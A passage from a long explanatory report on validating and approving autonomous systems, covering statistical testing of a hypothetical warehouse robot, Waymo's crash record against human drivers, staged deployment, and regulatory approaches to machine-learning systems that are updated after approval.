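| Failures allowed | Multiple of 1/p needed at 95% | Road deaths example | Robot example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million miles | 3.0 million hours |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million miles | 4.7 million hours |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million miles | 6.3 million hours |

The tester has to choose the row before the test starts. Suppose the maker plans for no failures, sees one after 2 million hours, and extends the test to 4.7 million. A robot exactly at the limit now has two chances to pass, so its probability of passing by luck rises from 5 to 7.6 per cent. ISO 21448, the carmakers' standard for hazards that arise without a fault, contains the same zero-failure formula, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that this kind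 of test cannot be extended. Whether the maker has to change the system and start again depends on how severe the failure could have been.

The same reasoning shows that the warehouse robot's safety case needs more test evidence. The detector missed the worker in 6 of 2,000 staged approaches, or 0.3 per cent, against a permitted 0.5 per cent. But the 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate is 0.59 per cent, so 2,000 approaches are too few to show that the detector meets the limit. If misses continued at the same rate, the maker would need about 4,000 approaches in total. The sample of 40 approaches with hooded coats in dim light was too small whatever the result, because even with no misses it would only have shown a miss rate below about 7 per cent.

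### What the formula assumes

The formula treats every hour as an independent trial. Suppose the 500 robots work in only ten warehouses, and one warehouse in twenty has a type of floor or lighting that makes the robots dangerous. There is a 60 per cent chance that none of the ten has it. The maker could report 3 million failure-free hours, although its sample for this hazard would be only ten warehouses.

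*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts that successive miles driven by a car are independent tests. It finds that seeing some failures can allow the assessor's confidence in the car to keep growing towards certainty. One possible explanation is that a long clean record may only mean that the tests were all alike, whereas scattered failures are evidence that they varied.

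The formula also assumes the system stays the same. If the maker retrains the detector halfway through the year, the new version has only 1.5 million clean hours by the end of it, which supports the claim with 78 per cent confidence. To count the earlier hours as well, the maker must argue that the change did not matter.

Test conditions must also match the conditions of use. A robot might never fail in bright aisles but fail ten times per million hours in dim ones. If 2 per cent of the test hours are in dim aisles, the average is 0.2 failures per million hours, well inside the limit. A customer whose building is dim throughout would have ten failures per million hours, fifty times the test average.

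Somebody also has to notice and record each failure, and a failure that blinds a scanner for an hour while nobody walks past may go unnoticed. When records do not show which type of failure occurred, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends calculating the confidence for every possibility and using the lowest. For example, two failures of uncertain type can be divided between two types in three ways, which requires three calculations.

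These assumptions never hold perfectly, but a contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* defends the formula as a check on overclaiming. If a maker has too few miles to support its claim even when every assumption is true, there is no need to argue about the assumptions.

### Prior evidence and Bayesian inference

The zero-failure calculation uses only the test results and leaves out other evidence, such as analysis of the design. Bayesian inference starts from the assessor's confidence before the test and updates it with the results, but it normally requires a complete probability distribution for the failure rate. An assessor who chooses a distribution for convenience adds unjustified assumptions, which can determine the answer when there are few or no failures.

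Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, propose a more cautious method. The assessor states only what she can defend, for example that she is 90 per cent confident the robot meets an engineering goal of one failure in 10 million hours. The method then searches all the distributions consistent with that statement and uses the least favourable one. For a test without failures, the worst case is a robot that either just meets the goal or is just over the legal limit. With prior confidence θ, goal ε and limit p, the confidence after T clean hours is at least:

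θe^(−εT) / (θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT))

For a limit of one failure in a million hours and the goal above, the robot needs these amounts of testing to reach 95 per cent:

| Confidence before the test | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 0.8 million |
| 95% | None |

Prior confidence can reduce the testing needed, but the maker has to justify that confidence. An assessor who starts out 50 per cent confident needs slightly more testing than the classical formula requires, although the comparison is rough because the two methods mean different things by confidence. If she starts out 95 per cent confident, she already believes the conclusion and the test is unnecessary. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly finds that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the mileage for automated vehicles to a feasible level.

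The next dispute is over where the 90 per cent came from. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in the same way, proved free of dangerous faults after long use. They expect the best support to come from simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning. The method therefore suits the warehouse robot's scanner, which has many predecessors, but helps least with its detector, which has few and most needs the support. A maker also has an interest in a high starting figure, so an assessor should see the result for several values, including one unfavourable to the maker.

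### Staging and simulating rare events

Nothing dangerous happens in most hours of operation, so a tester can save time by staging the dangerous moments. Suppose a worker steps in front of a robot once in every 100 hours. To keep such collisions below one per million hours, the robot must fail in fewer than one in 10,000 of these encounters. Showing that takes about 30,000 staged encounters with a dummy and no collision. At one encounter a minute, the tests would take 500 hours instead of 3 million hours of ordinary operation.

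The saving depends on workers stepping out only once in 100 hours. If they actually step out every 10 hours, the same tests support a limit ten times weaker. The tests also cover only this type of encounter, and the full list of scenarios has to include dangers that nobody has met yet. Scenario testing therefore avoids an impractical amount of driving but relies on a claim that the list is complete. A tester can support that claim by watching real warehouses but can't prove it.

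Simulation takes even less effort per encounter. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously and simulated more than 10 billion. Simulated miles are useful as evidence only to the extent that the simulator is credible. Checking its credibility means confirming that the software solves its equations correctly, comparing its results with physical tests, and stating the conditions for which the comparison holds. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's draft guidance on automated driving includes a framework for judging simulation credibility.

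Spot checks prove less than they seem to. If the shuttle's authority picks 20 of the 10,000 simulated encounters at random and all 20 match the track results, it can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 14 per cent of the simulations are wrong, which could still be more than 1,300. If all 300 track tests matched, the figure would fall to 1 per cent, provided the company had not chosen easy encounters to test. Choosing easy encounters matters less for braking distances than for detection, since a detector that recognises a simulated pedestrian may not recognise a real one in the rain.

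### Redundancy and the price of independence

Redundancy can, in theory, reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the robot is allowed to hit a worker in an open aisle at most once in a million encounters. Testing that directly would take 3 million encounters. But the detector and the scanner would both have to fail for the robot to hit someone, so the maker could run 3,000 tests on each to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 encounters. Multiplying the two rates gives one in a million after 6,000 tests.

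If dust or a power fault disables the scanner in one of every 100 encounters that the detector misses, the true rate could be one in 100,000, ten times the limit. Ruling this out by counting would take a lot of testing, because the maker would need to collect about 3,000 detector misses and find the scanner working every time. Engineers therefore have to use the design to argue that the detector and scanner fail independently, by pointing to separate circuits, separate power supplies and sensors that work on different physical principles. Redundancy reduces the testing needed only to the extent that this argument is sound.

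### Leading indicators

Near misses are far more common than injuries, so a regulator that could rely on them would learn much sooner. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, a British study, argues that a single measure based on traffic safety statistics is not enough. It recommends combining lagging indicators, such as crashes, with leading indicators that give earlier warning.

The European Commission presented a test of leading indicators at the October 2026 meeting in Sydney. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the researchers used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a US project that recorded ordinary people's driving. They measured how well each indicator distinguished crashes from normal driving using the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous on the indicator than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving. A score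 of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832.

Despite these good scores, neither indicator can replace crash data. Suppose an alarm based on distance detects 80 per cent of crashes and also goes off in 20 per cent of normal driving. If one recorded stretch in 100,000 ends in a crash, there will be about 25,000 false alarms for each true one. A short distance just before a crash is also partly a feature of the crash itself. It would be more useful to know whether fleets with fewer close approaches later injure fewer people, but data on human drivers cannot show this for automated cars, because an automated car might keep a perfect distance from other cars and still fail to recognise a child.

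Test evidence is weaker when companies can influence the indicator. Developers have often cited a falling rate of disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over from an automated car. Zhao and colleagues consider this trend useful for planning but argue against basing safety claims on it. The rate can fall because the car has improved, but also because the company chose easier routes or its drivers came to trust the car more.

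### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Researchers can now compare the actual crashes of driverless cars and human drivers, at least for one company, Waymo. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the largest recent independent study, and comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. It compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same areas.

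The main difficulty was that companies had to report every scrape, while human drivers often report nothing. The researchers read the reports and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors. They judged that only 22 per cent of 736 crashes across all companies might meet that test. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of those.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
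|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Fatal | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | No interval given |

Waymo's overall crash rate was therefore 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. The last few rows are based on much less evidence. With only three cyclist crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from less than half the human rate to more than three times it. Waymo's rate in Austin was 3 per cent higher than the human rate, but the comparison covers very few miles. In seven Waymo crashes, the severity of any injury was unknown. Even if somebody was hurt in all seven, the injury rate would be about 70 per cent lower than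 the human rate.

Waymo's own, larger comparison, *Safety Impact*, covers 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026 and reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had. It also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, which works out at about 3 crashes instead of 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be between roughly 85 and 99 per cent, allowing for chance alone.

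The two studies find almost exactly the same reduction in injury crashes, but they use very different numbers. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes, which raises its benchmark by about half. It also gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars mostly drive, whereas the IIHS study covers the whole urban area. When counting its own cars' crashes, Waymo includes minor injuries that the IIHS study excludes.

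The confidence intervals cover only chance, so they reflect none of this. A comparison deliberately unfair to Waymo would set its own, higher count of injury crashes against the lower IIHS benchmark. Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 per million miles is still 55 per cent below that benchmark of 1.49. The size of the benefit is therefore open to dispute, but it is hard to find a benchmark that eliminates it.

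Analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Both studies exclude motorways, and Waymo notes that its cities have no appreciable snow. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes, and nobody has the mileage data to correct for this difference.

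About half the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were also empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo answers that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated also fell by 82 per cent. Empty seats therefore cannot explain most of the difference.

For a regulator, the most important objection is that the human benchmark is the average driver, while Regulation 185 requires a competent and careful one. Waymo says it cannot build a comparable crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody records how far they drive. The nearest substitute comes from insurance claims. A study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), found 90 per cent fewer injury claims than for people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance.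 This comparison does not isolate careful drivers, but it suggests that old vehicles do not account for the gap.

These results apply only to Waymo, because other companies publish little or no mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which does not require mileage, so it can include every company that reports to the federal government. However, two companies could have the same mix even if one's cars crashed ten times as often. Teoh and colleagues want the government to require standard mileage reports, which seems the cheapest way to improve the evidence.

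### What the mileage shows about deaths

The IIHS study found no deaths involving Waymo's driverless cars over 50 million miles, but this is weak evidence that they have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had no fatal crashes over that distance about a third of the time.

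Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles is a poor benchmark for Waymo's 271.3 million, although the totals are close, because it assumes no deaths and uses a national rate of deaths per mile on all roads. Rates for city streets are not comparable with that rate, since they count every vehicle involved in a fatal crash. If the IIHS rate applied to all of Waymo's miles, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes. Waymo does not publish its number of fatal crashes separately, but it has had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, which sets a rough maximum. Zero fatal crashes would be strong evidence of an improvement, since human drivers would have had none only once in 400 times. Three would be weak evidence, since human drivers would have had three or fewer about 15 per cent of the time.

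Waymo says it has not driven enough to detect a difference in deaths. It instead cites a study in which it simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The study is useful evidence about how human drivers' mistakes kill people, but it cannot reveal new kinds of crash that only an automated car would cause, such as the dragging in the Cruise collision.

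The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, because many of the same crashes cause both. But no count of deaths has yet shown this, and a result for one fleet on city streets would not apply to motorways or to another company's software.

### Staged deployment

Waymo collected this evidence by carrying passengers, which is how Kalra and Paddock's problem has been solved in practice. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) points out that only deployment at scale can resolve the uncertainty about a car's safety, yet that uncertainty is a reason not to deploy. It proposes basing the decision to deploy on testing, sound engineering, feedback from the road and the company's safety culture together.

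Waymo cites RAND modelling in which releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The argument is sound if the cars really are slightly safer, but a company cannot establish that from road data before release. A staged deployment limits the damage if the assumption is wrong. For the warehouse robot, it might look like this:

| Stage | Fleet | Clean hours so far | Failure rate excluded at 95% |
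|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 robots for six months | 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 hours |
| 2 | 100 robots for six months | 330,000 | Above 1 in 110,000 hours |
| 3 | 500 robots for a year | 3.3 million | Above 1 in 1.1 million hours |

The danger comes from increasing the operating hours too quickly. After the first stage, the maker has ruled out only dangerous failure rates above one in 10,000 hours. At that rate, the 300,000 hours of the second stage would produce 30 dangerous failures. In general, if the next stage is m times as long as all the operation so far without a dangerous failure, up to about 3m such failures in it would be consistent with the evidence. Doubling the total hours each time would keep that number at three, but the maker would need about seven doublings to get from 30,000 hours to 3 million. To grow faster, the maker has to make each failure less harmful, for example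 by limiting the robots to 0.5 metres per second or to aisles without pedestrians.

Those restrictions limit what the maker can learn, because hours of operation at 0.5 metres per second are poor evidence about a robot travelling at 1.5. At each stage, the maker should therefore change either the number of robots or the conditions, not both. It should try a higher speed on a few robots first.

Stopping rules have to be set before the results come in, because a company with customers waiting will find reasons to treat any particular failure as unusual. A serious injury might stop the whole fleet until somebody has found the cause, while a dangerous failure that hurt nobody might only stop the fleet from expanding. The rule for near misses needs a numerical threshold. If a fleet normally has ten a month, chance alone will produce 19 or more in fewer than one month in a hundred, so 19 is a reasonable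 trigger for an investigation.

The maker should check every day for reasons to stop, but decide whether to expand the fleet only at the planned points. The daily checks will cause some false alarms, but extra decisions about expansion would give an unsafe robot more chances to pass. The regulator also needs the power to hold a fleet at its current size, a power that California's DMV proposed for driverless cars in 2025. Without it, the maker alone decides whether its own stopping rule has been met.

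## Approving systems that learn or change after approval

Test evidence applies to one version of the software, so a maker that retrains the warehouse robot's person detector every three months never builds up a long record for any version. The maker may have good reasons to retrain, such as workers wearing a new kind of coat. Full re-approval each time would delay that improvement, but without any check the authority would soon have no evidence about the robots in use.

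### What an approval can certify

How much of an approval survives depends on what changes and who controls the change:

| Case | Example for the warehouse robot | What an approval can certify |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | The detector stays as delivered | How that version behaves in the stated operating domain |
| Periodic update | The maker retrains the detector and sends it to every robot | The current version, and the limits and tests for later ones |
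| Adaptation within fixed limits | Each robot adjusts its estimate of the floor's grip between two set values | The worst behaviour possible within the limits |
| Unrestricted learning | Each robot keeps retraining its own detector on what it sees | Only the parts that do not learn, such as the brakes and scanner |

The approval of a detector with frozen parameters can still go out of date, because its surroundings can change. The approval therefore has to state the tested conditions precisely enough for someone to notice when they no longer hold.

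Certifying a system that adapts within limits takes more than testing both ends of the range, because the worst case is a wrong estimate of the conditions. For example, a warehouse robot may need 1.05 metres to stop from top speed on a floor with good grip and 1.8 metres on a wet one. If it assumes good grip on a wet floor, it allows only 1.05 metres and hits something 1.5 metres away. The tester therefore has to combine every estimate with every floor. That is manageable for one adjustable value, but 20 values with two extremes each already give more than a million combinations, and a neural network has far more than 20 parameters.

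If each robot in a fleet of 500 kept retraining its own detector, the maker would soon have 500 different detectors, and a test of one would be weak evidence about the rest. A robot that worked among people who never crouched might stop recognising crouching workers. European machinery law sets extra design requirements for such "self-evolving" behaviour. An authority could still approve the robot if the brakes, speed limits and scanner protected people whatever the detector did, but it could not certify the detector itself.

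### Change plans approved in advance

For periodic updates, the most developed legal tool comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device it covers. Congress gave it explicit power to do so in December 2022, and the agency's guidance, which it finalised two years later, asks for a plan in three parts:

1. The maker describes each planned change specifically enough for somebody to verify it later. It also states whether every device will receive the same change or each site will get its own.
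2. It sets out how it will make and test the changes. This protocol covers the new data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way users will receive and learn about the update.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release a change that follows it without a new application. The maker cannot use the plan to release a change that fails its pass mark or gives the device a new intended use.

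An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software tells a nurse or doctor how to move an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart. In the main study, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned 30 patients each, and experts could judge the size of the heart's main pumping chamber in nearly 99 per cent of the patients. The maker's application included a plan for future changes to the software. The FDA's rule for this class of device now requires such a plan, which must state how large a change has to be before it could affect safety and how the maker will test smaller changes.

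The advantage of this method is that the regulator and the maker agree on the pass mark before the maker has a finished update it wants to release. However, the plan cannot cover changes that nobody foresaw, and its tests can miss problems if the list of things to test is incomplete. The plan also has to require that every update be compared with the version the authority originally approved, because if each version may be slightly worse than the last, ten small losses can add up to a large one.

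### An update for the warehouse robot

Suppose the authority has approved a similar plan for the warehouse robot. The maker may retrain the detector on new pictures, but it may not change the camera, the speeds or the operating domain. For an update to pass, the maker must show with 95 per cent confidence that the detector misses workers in fewer than 0.5 per cent of approaches. The plan also lists groups of workers by posture, clothing or lighting, and the updated detector must not do worse than the approved version for any of them by more than chance can explain.

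The approved version tends to miss hooded coats in dim light, so the maker adds thousands of pictures of them and retrains. This is a periodic update within the plan. The team then stages 6,000 approaches, records the camera images and runs the approved and retrained versions on the same recordings, so changes in lighting cannot cause a difference in the results.

| Workers | Approaches | Missed by approved version | Missed by retrained version |
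|---|---|---|---|
| Standing or walking | 5,400 | 17 | 2 |
| Crouching | 600 | 1 | 7 |
| All | 6,000 | 18 | 9 |

The retrained detector halves the misses overall, and the upper bound on its overall miss rate is about 0.26 per cent, well inside the limit. But it misses crouching workers seven times as often. The approved version missed a crouching worker in one approach, and the retrained version missed her in that approach and six others. If the two versions were equally good at detecting crouching workers, all six disagreements would go against the retrained version only once in 64 times.

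That is still not conclusive, because if the plan lists 20 groups, at least one would show such a pattern by chance about a quarter of the time. The team therefore stages another 600 approaches with crouching workers. The new version misses six and the approved version misses none, so the decline is real.

The overall improvement also depends on how often people crouch. Crouching people made up a tenth of the first test. If they made up more than about 22 per cent of encounters, as they might in a warehouse with most of its stock on low shelves, the new version would miss more people than the old one. A collision would probably also be worse for them, since a crouching worker's head is closer to the height of the robot.

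The update fails under the plan, so the approved version stays in use. The maker could seek separate approval for the new detector combined with a fixed speed limit of 0.5 metres per second beside low shelves, but it decides to add pictures of crouching workers and train the detector again. It has to test the next candidate on fresh recordings, because its developers have studied the old ones and may have fitted the detector to them.

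When a candidate passes, the maker releases it in steps. The new detector first runs in the background on ten robots, where the team logs its output but the planner does not use it. It then controls those ten robots, and later the whole fleet. Whenever the scanner stops a robot for a person, the team checks whether the detector had already detected them. The maker restores the approved version if a robot touches anybody, or if the new detector misses people more often than the old one did on the same robots.

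To make that possible, each robot stores the approved detector with its matching planner settings, and switches only while parked. Going back may not be safe if the warehouse has installed new racks that only the new version was tested with, because the old version's test evidence no longer covers the building. The robots then need a simpler fallback, such as limiting their speed to 0.5 metres per second everywhere, so that the scanner alone can stop them in time.

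### Audited update processes

Carmakers update far more software than any authority could retest. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, therefore concentrates on how they manage updates. Britain's approval authority explains in VCA's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that this takes a very different approach from conventional regulations, because assessors audit the maker's management system and interview the people involved. The process works roughly as follows:

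1. The authority audits the maker's update process and issues a certificate for up to three years. According to Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, an online copy of the text, the authority may check compliance at any time and withdraw the certificate.
2. The maker keeps a record of every software version in the approved systems, so that an inspector can establish what a car is running.
3. Before each update, the maker works out which systems it could affect. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) lists three things to consider: whether the approval documents need changing, whether the old test results still cover the vehicle, and whether a changed function affects the approval.
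4. If the approval is affected, the maker applies to extend it. Otherwise it can release the update and keep a record of the purpose, the systems affected and the tests passed.
5. If installation fails, the car must be able to restore the previous version or reach a safe state.

This suits a change to headlamp control software, because an engineer can say whether the old light measurements still apply. It is harder to apply to a retrained detector. On a strict reading, every update would need a new approval because all the old results came from different parameters, while on a loose reading none would, because the function is still "detect people". According to GlobalAutoRegs, the list of further work on the UN's automated driving rules includes system updates and thresholds, so the drafters have recognised the problem.

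The regulation's fallback is also narrower than the warehouse robot's. It covers an update that fails to install, but the detector that missed crouching workers would have installed successfully. If a maker's certificate expires, its existing vehicle approvals remain valid, so a maker whose process has deteriorated does not automatically lose them.

### A simple monitor that overrides the learned part

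Some updates would need much less scrutiny if a mistake in the learned component could not cause harm. Engineers can arrange this with a runtime monitor that overrides dangerous commands, such as the governor that Luckcuck and colleagues recommend for nuclear robots. In the best-known design, called Simplex, a complex controller runs the machine as long as it stays within limits that engineers have verified. If the machine is about to leave those limits, a simpler controller must take over while recovery is still possible.

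For the warehouse robot, the monitor could limit the speed. The robot travels vt metres during its reaction time t and then v²/2a metres while braking at a. If a person could appear d metres ahead, the robot can stop in time only if:

v ≤ √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1.5 metres per second squared, the speed limit is 0.96 metres per second for a distance of half a metre, and 0.53 for 20 centimetres. The monitor takes the positions of the gaps between racks from a map and passes on the lower of the planner's speed and this limit. An assessor can check such a program line by line. The maker could then replace the detector every week without weakening the claim that the robot passes gaps slowly.

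Monitors of this kind have a good record in at least one demanding use. The US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with a system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map and pulls up if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. It overrides a person rather than a neural network, but the principle is the same.

The monitor slows the robot at every gap, as if somebody were standing behind it, even where the camera has a clear view. The maker therefore loses much of the performance benefit it trained the detector to provide. The monitor also depends on its inputs, so it does not cover a gap created by, for example, a stack of pallets that is not on the map.

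Engineers can write a simple check for speed or distance but not for recognition. No short program can confirm that a picture contains no crouching worker, which is why the maker used a neural network. Monitors therefore work best where the system has a safe action that does not depend on recognising anything. A slow robot in an aisle can stop safely, but a car on a motorway often cannot, because braking hard for no reason can cause a crash.

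### Safety cases updated from operating data

Where the learned component has to be trusted, the maker needs to keep its safety case up to date while the robot is in use. The maker can attach a measurement and a threshold to each claim in the safety case. It could measure how often stock blocks the camera's view to check the claim that the warehouse stays within the assumed conditions. Any near miss from a hazard the maker hadn't listed counts against the claim that it has found the ways the robot could injure someone. When a measurement crosses its threshold, the maker can no longer rely on that claim and has to restrict the robot until somebody has reviewed the argument.

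The machine can do some of this checking itself. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose giving it a "safety model" of the assumptions and limits in its safety case, and a "self model" of how its parts should behave. For example, if a sensor should report 20 times a second but reports only 10 times, the software can infer a fault and rely on other sensors. A sensor that reports on time but has lost its calibration is harder to detect. Fisher and colleagues use "self-certification" in an unusual sense, to mean that the machine assesses whether it is still within the bounds of its certificate. They do not expect it to recertify itself.

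Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, go further and tie the machine's permission to operate to continuous measurement. They define compliance as the distance between the machine's current state, S(t), and a certified region, B:

Δ(t) = inf ‖S(t) − b‖, over all b in B

The distance is zero as long as the machine stays inside the region. Eide and Holt concede that nobody can measure the distance as a single number, so an operator would monitor substitutes such as software versions, task performance and sensor data.

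Several of the rules would be useful even without the formula. If the machine's behaviour drifts, its permitted scope shrinks automatically, and only a human review can widen it again. If the surroundings drift, the certificate itself needs review, because the tests behind it are out of date and restricting the robot does not fix that. A robot that loses its permission should not always stop immediately. If a care robot is lifting a patient at the time, it should first put the patient down safely.

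Eide and Holt also point out that a rule based on the worst score ever recorded would eventually disable any machine. If one daily check in 1,000 gives a falsely low reading, the chance of at least one false reading within 1,000 days is 63 per cent. They would therefore disregard a single bad reading until somebody has confirmed it. They also describe how a suspended machine could be reinstated through human-confirmed actions, a supervised trial and an audit, since operators who expect every suspension to be permanent have a reason to hide problems.

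The proposal is untested, as Eide and Holt have no data from deployed robots, give no validated thresholds and report no rates of missed or false alarms. Setting the thresholds is the hard part, because staff will learn to ignore the alarms if they are too tight, while loose ones will leave the paperwork looking reassuring as the detector gets worse. A regulator could reasonably adopt the rule that permissions shrink automatically and grow only after review, but there is no evidence yet that the whole scheme would detect a dangerous change in time.

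### Provisional licences

People in risky professions also change after they qualify, and licensing systems allow for it. In Britain, newly qualified doctors work under supervision for a year with provisional registration before they can register fully. Many places bar new drivers from carrying young passengers or driving at night. Under a similar provisional licence for a robot, the authority would limit where it worked, what it did and how independently it acted, and would lift these limits as the robot's record grew.

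The nearest real case is in European vehicle law. Makers are starting to offer driver assistance based on end-to-end models, in which a single large neural network turns camera and sensor data directly into steering and braking. The driver remains responsible. *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), a set of slides from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, explains that such systems may not meet all the UN's requirements for driver assistance. Engineers sometimes cannot make them keep to specific limits, and traditional tests are hard to repeat on them.

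Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law allows an exemption for new technology. The maker must explain why its system is incompatible with the rules, describe the measures that make it at least as safe as the rules require, and prove this with test results. The RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, then assesses the maker's safety management, safety concept and simulation tools, tests the car on a track and on public roads, and reviews the safety concept again. The process includes a "Driving Behaviour Exam", and the slides emphasise real-world performance and statistical relevance as well as individual test cases.

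The resulting approval at first covers only one member state. Other countries can choose whether to accept it until the European Commission decides whether to extend it to the whole EU. The maker must monitor the exempted features in use and, according to Gouweleeuw and Mostert, assess how each software update affects the exemptions.

The comparison with people has limits. An examiner can judge a new driver in under an hour because the driver has already spent years learning to recognise children, dogs and ice. A model that passes the same exam may lack some or all of this knowledge. People also change gradually and one at a time, whereas an update can change every car in a fleet overnight. A machine's licence should therefore apply to a specific version and include the plan for changing that version as a condition.

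The authority does not have to hold machines to the same standard as people. Horst Eidenmüller, a law professor, argues in Oxford Law Blogs' *Law and Autonomous Systems Series* that a society may reasonably require machines to be much safer than humans before admitting them to practice, because we choose to admit machines but cannot avoid being surrounded by people. His argument applies to the final standard and does not settle how much risk the public should bear during the provisional period, when the evidence is weakest.

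### Aviation's limits on learning systems

Aviation has more experience with certifying software than almost any other industry, and it is starting with the easiest cases. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, sorts AI into three levels by how much the machine does. At level 1, the machine assists a person. At level 2, a person and the machine work as a team. Level 3 is advanced automation, in which the machine decides and acts with little or no human involvement.

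In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covers levels 1 and 2, and models that learn from data with or without labels. It leaves level 3, reinforcement learning and generative models for later work, so it would not cover a drone that flew and made all its decisions alone. A second proposal is meant to apply the general specifications to particular fields, such as aircraft design and air traffic control.

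In July 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI amended the aviation regulation, which sits above those specifications, as well as the machinery regulation. According to ERTICO, a European transport-technology partnership, the aim in aviation is to assess safety-critical AI consistently with the rules for high-risk AI.

Engineers also need an agreed method for showing compliance. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States, have been working since 2019 on a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for developing and certifying aviation products that use machine learning. Its drafts limit the first edition to models that developers train on labelled examples and freeze before use, which excludes systems that keep learning in flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 plan for AI safety similarly distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI,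 which continues to change.

These exclusions are sensible because an airline needs to know that the aircraft it flies today matches the one the authority approved. They also mean that aviation offers makers no tested way to certify a system that learns in use. Aviation's drafts can help makers with frozen models, and with periodic updates that go through the ordinary approval process for design changes.

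### Can an audit replace re-approval?

In October 2026 the Netherlands presented a different approach for road vehicles to the UN's working group on AI. Makers would run an "AI management system" alongside their existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would cover data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring in use, and would avoid AI-specific product tests and re-approval of model updates.

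The case for this is partly practical, because no authority could repeat the approval tests for every update. A maker that releases one every week would release about 156 during the three-year life of a Regulation 156 certificate. An audit can also find faults that a product test would miss. A British paper submitted to the same group in April, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists poor change management, safety processes that deteriorate over time, and a lack of independence between developers and testers. A detector may pass today's test despite these faults, but they make later versions less likely to pass.

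The objection is that a good process can produce a bad model. Suppose the warehouse robot's maker had never thought to list crouching workers as a separate group. An auditor would find trained staff, complete records and a regression test that every update had passed. The maker would have released the retrained detector with half as many misses overall, and the audit would not have shown that it was unsafe for crouching workers. Only testing the detector on crouching workers could reveal the problem.

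End-to-end driving makes this objection stronger. In a conventional self-driving car, the detector and planner are separate, so a maker that changes only the planner can argue that its tests of the detector still hold. An end-to-end model has no such separation, and retraining it to handle roundabouts could also change how it treats cyclists. To be safe, the maker has to assume that an update may affect every function.

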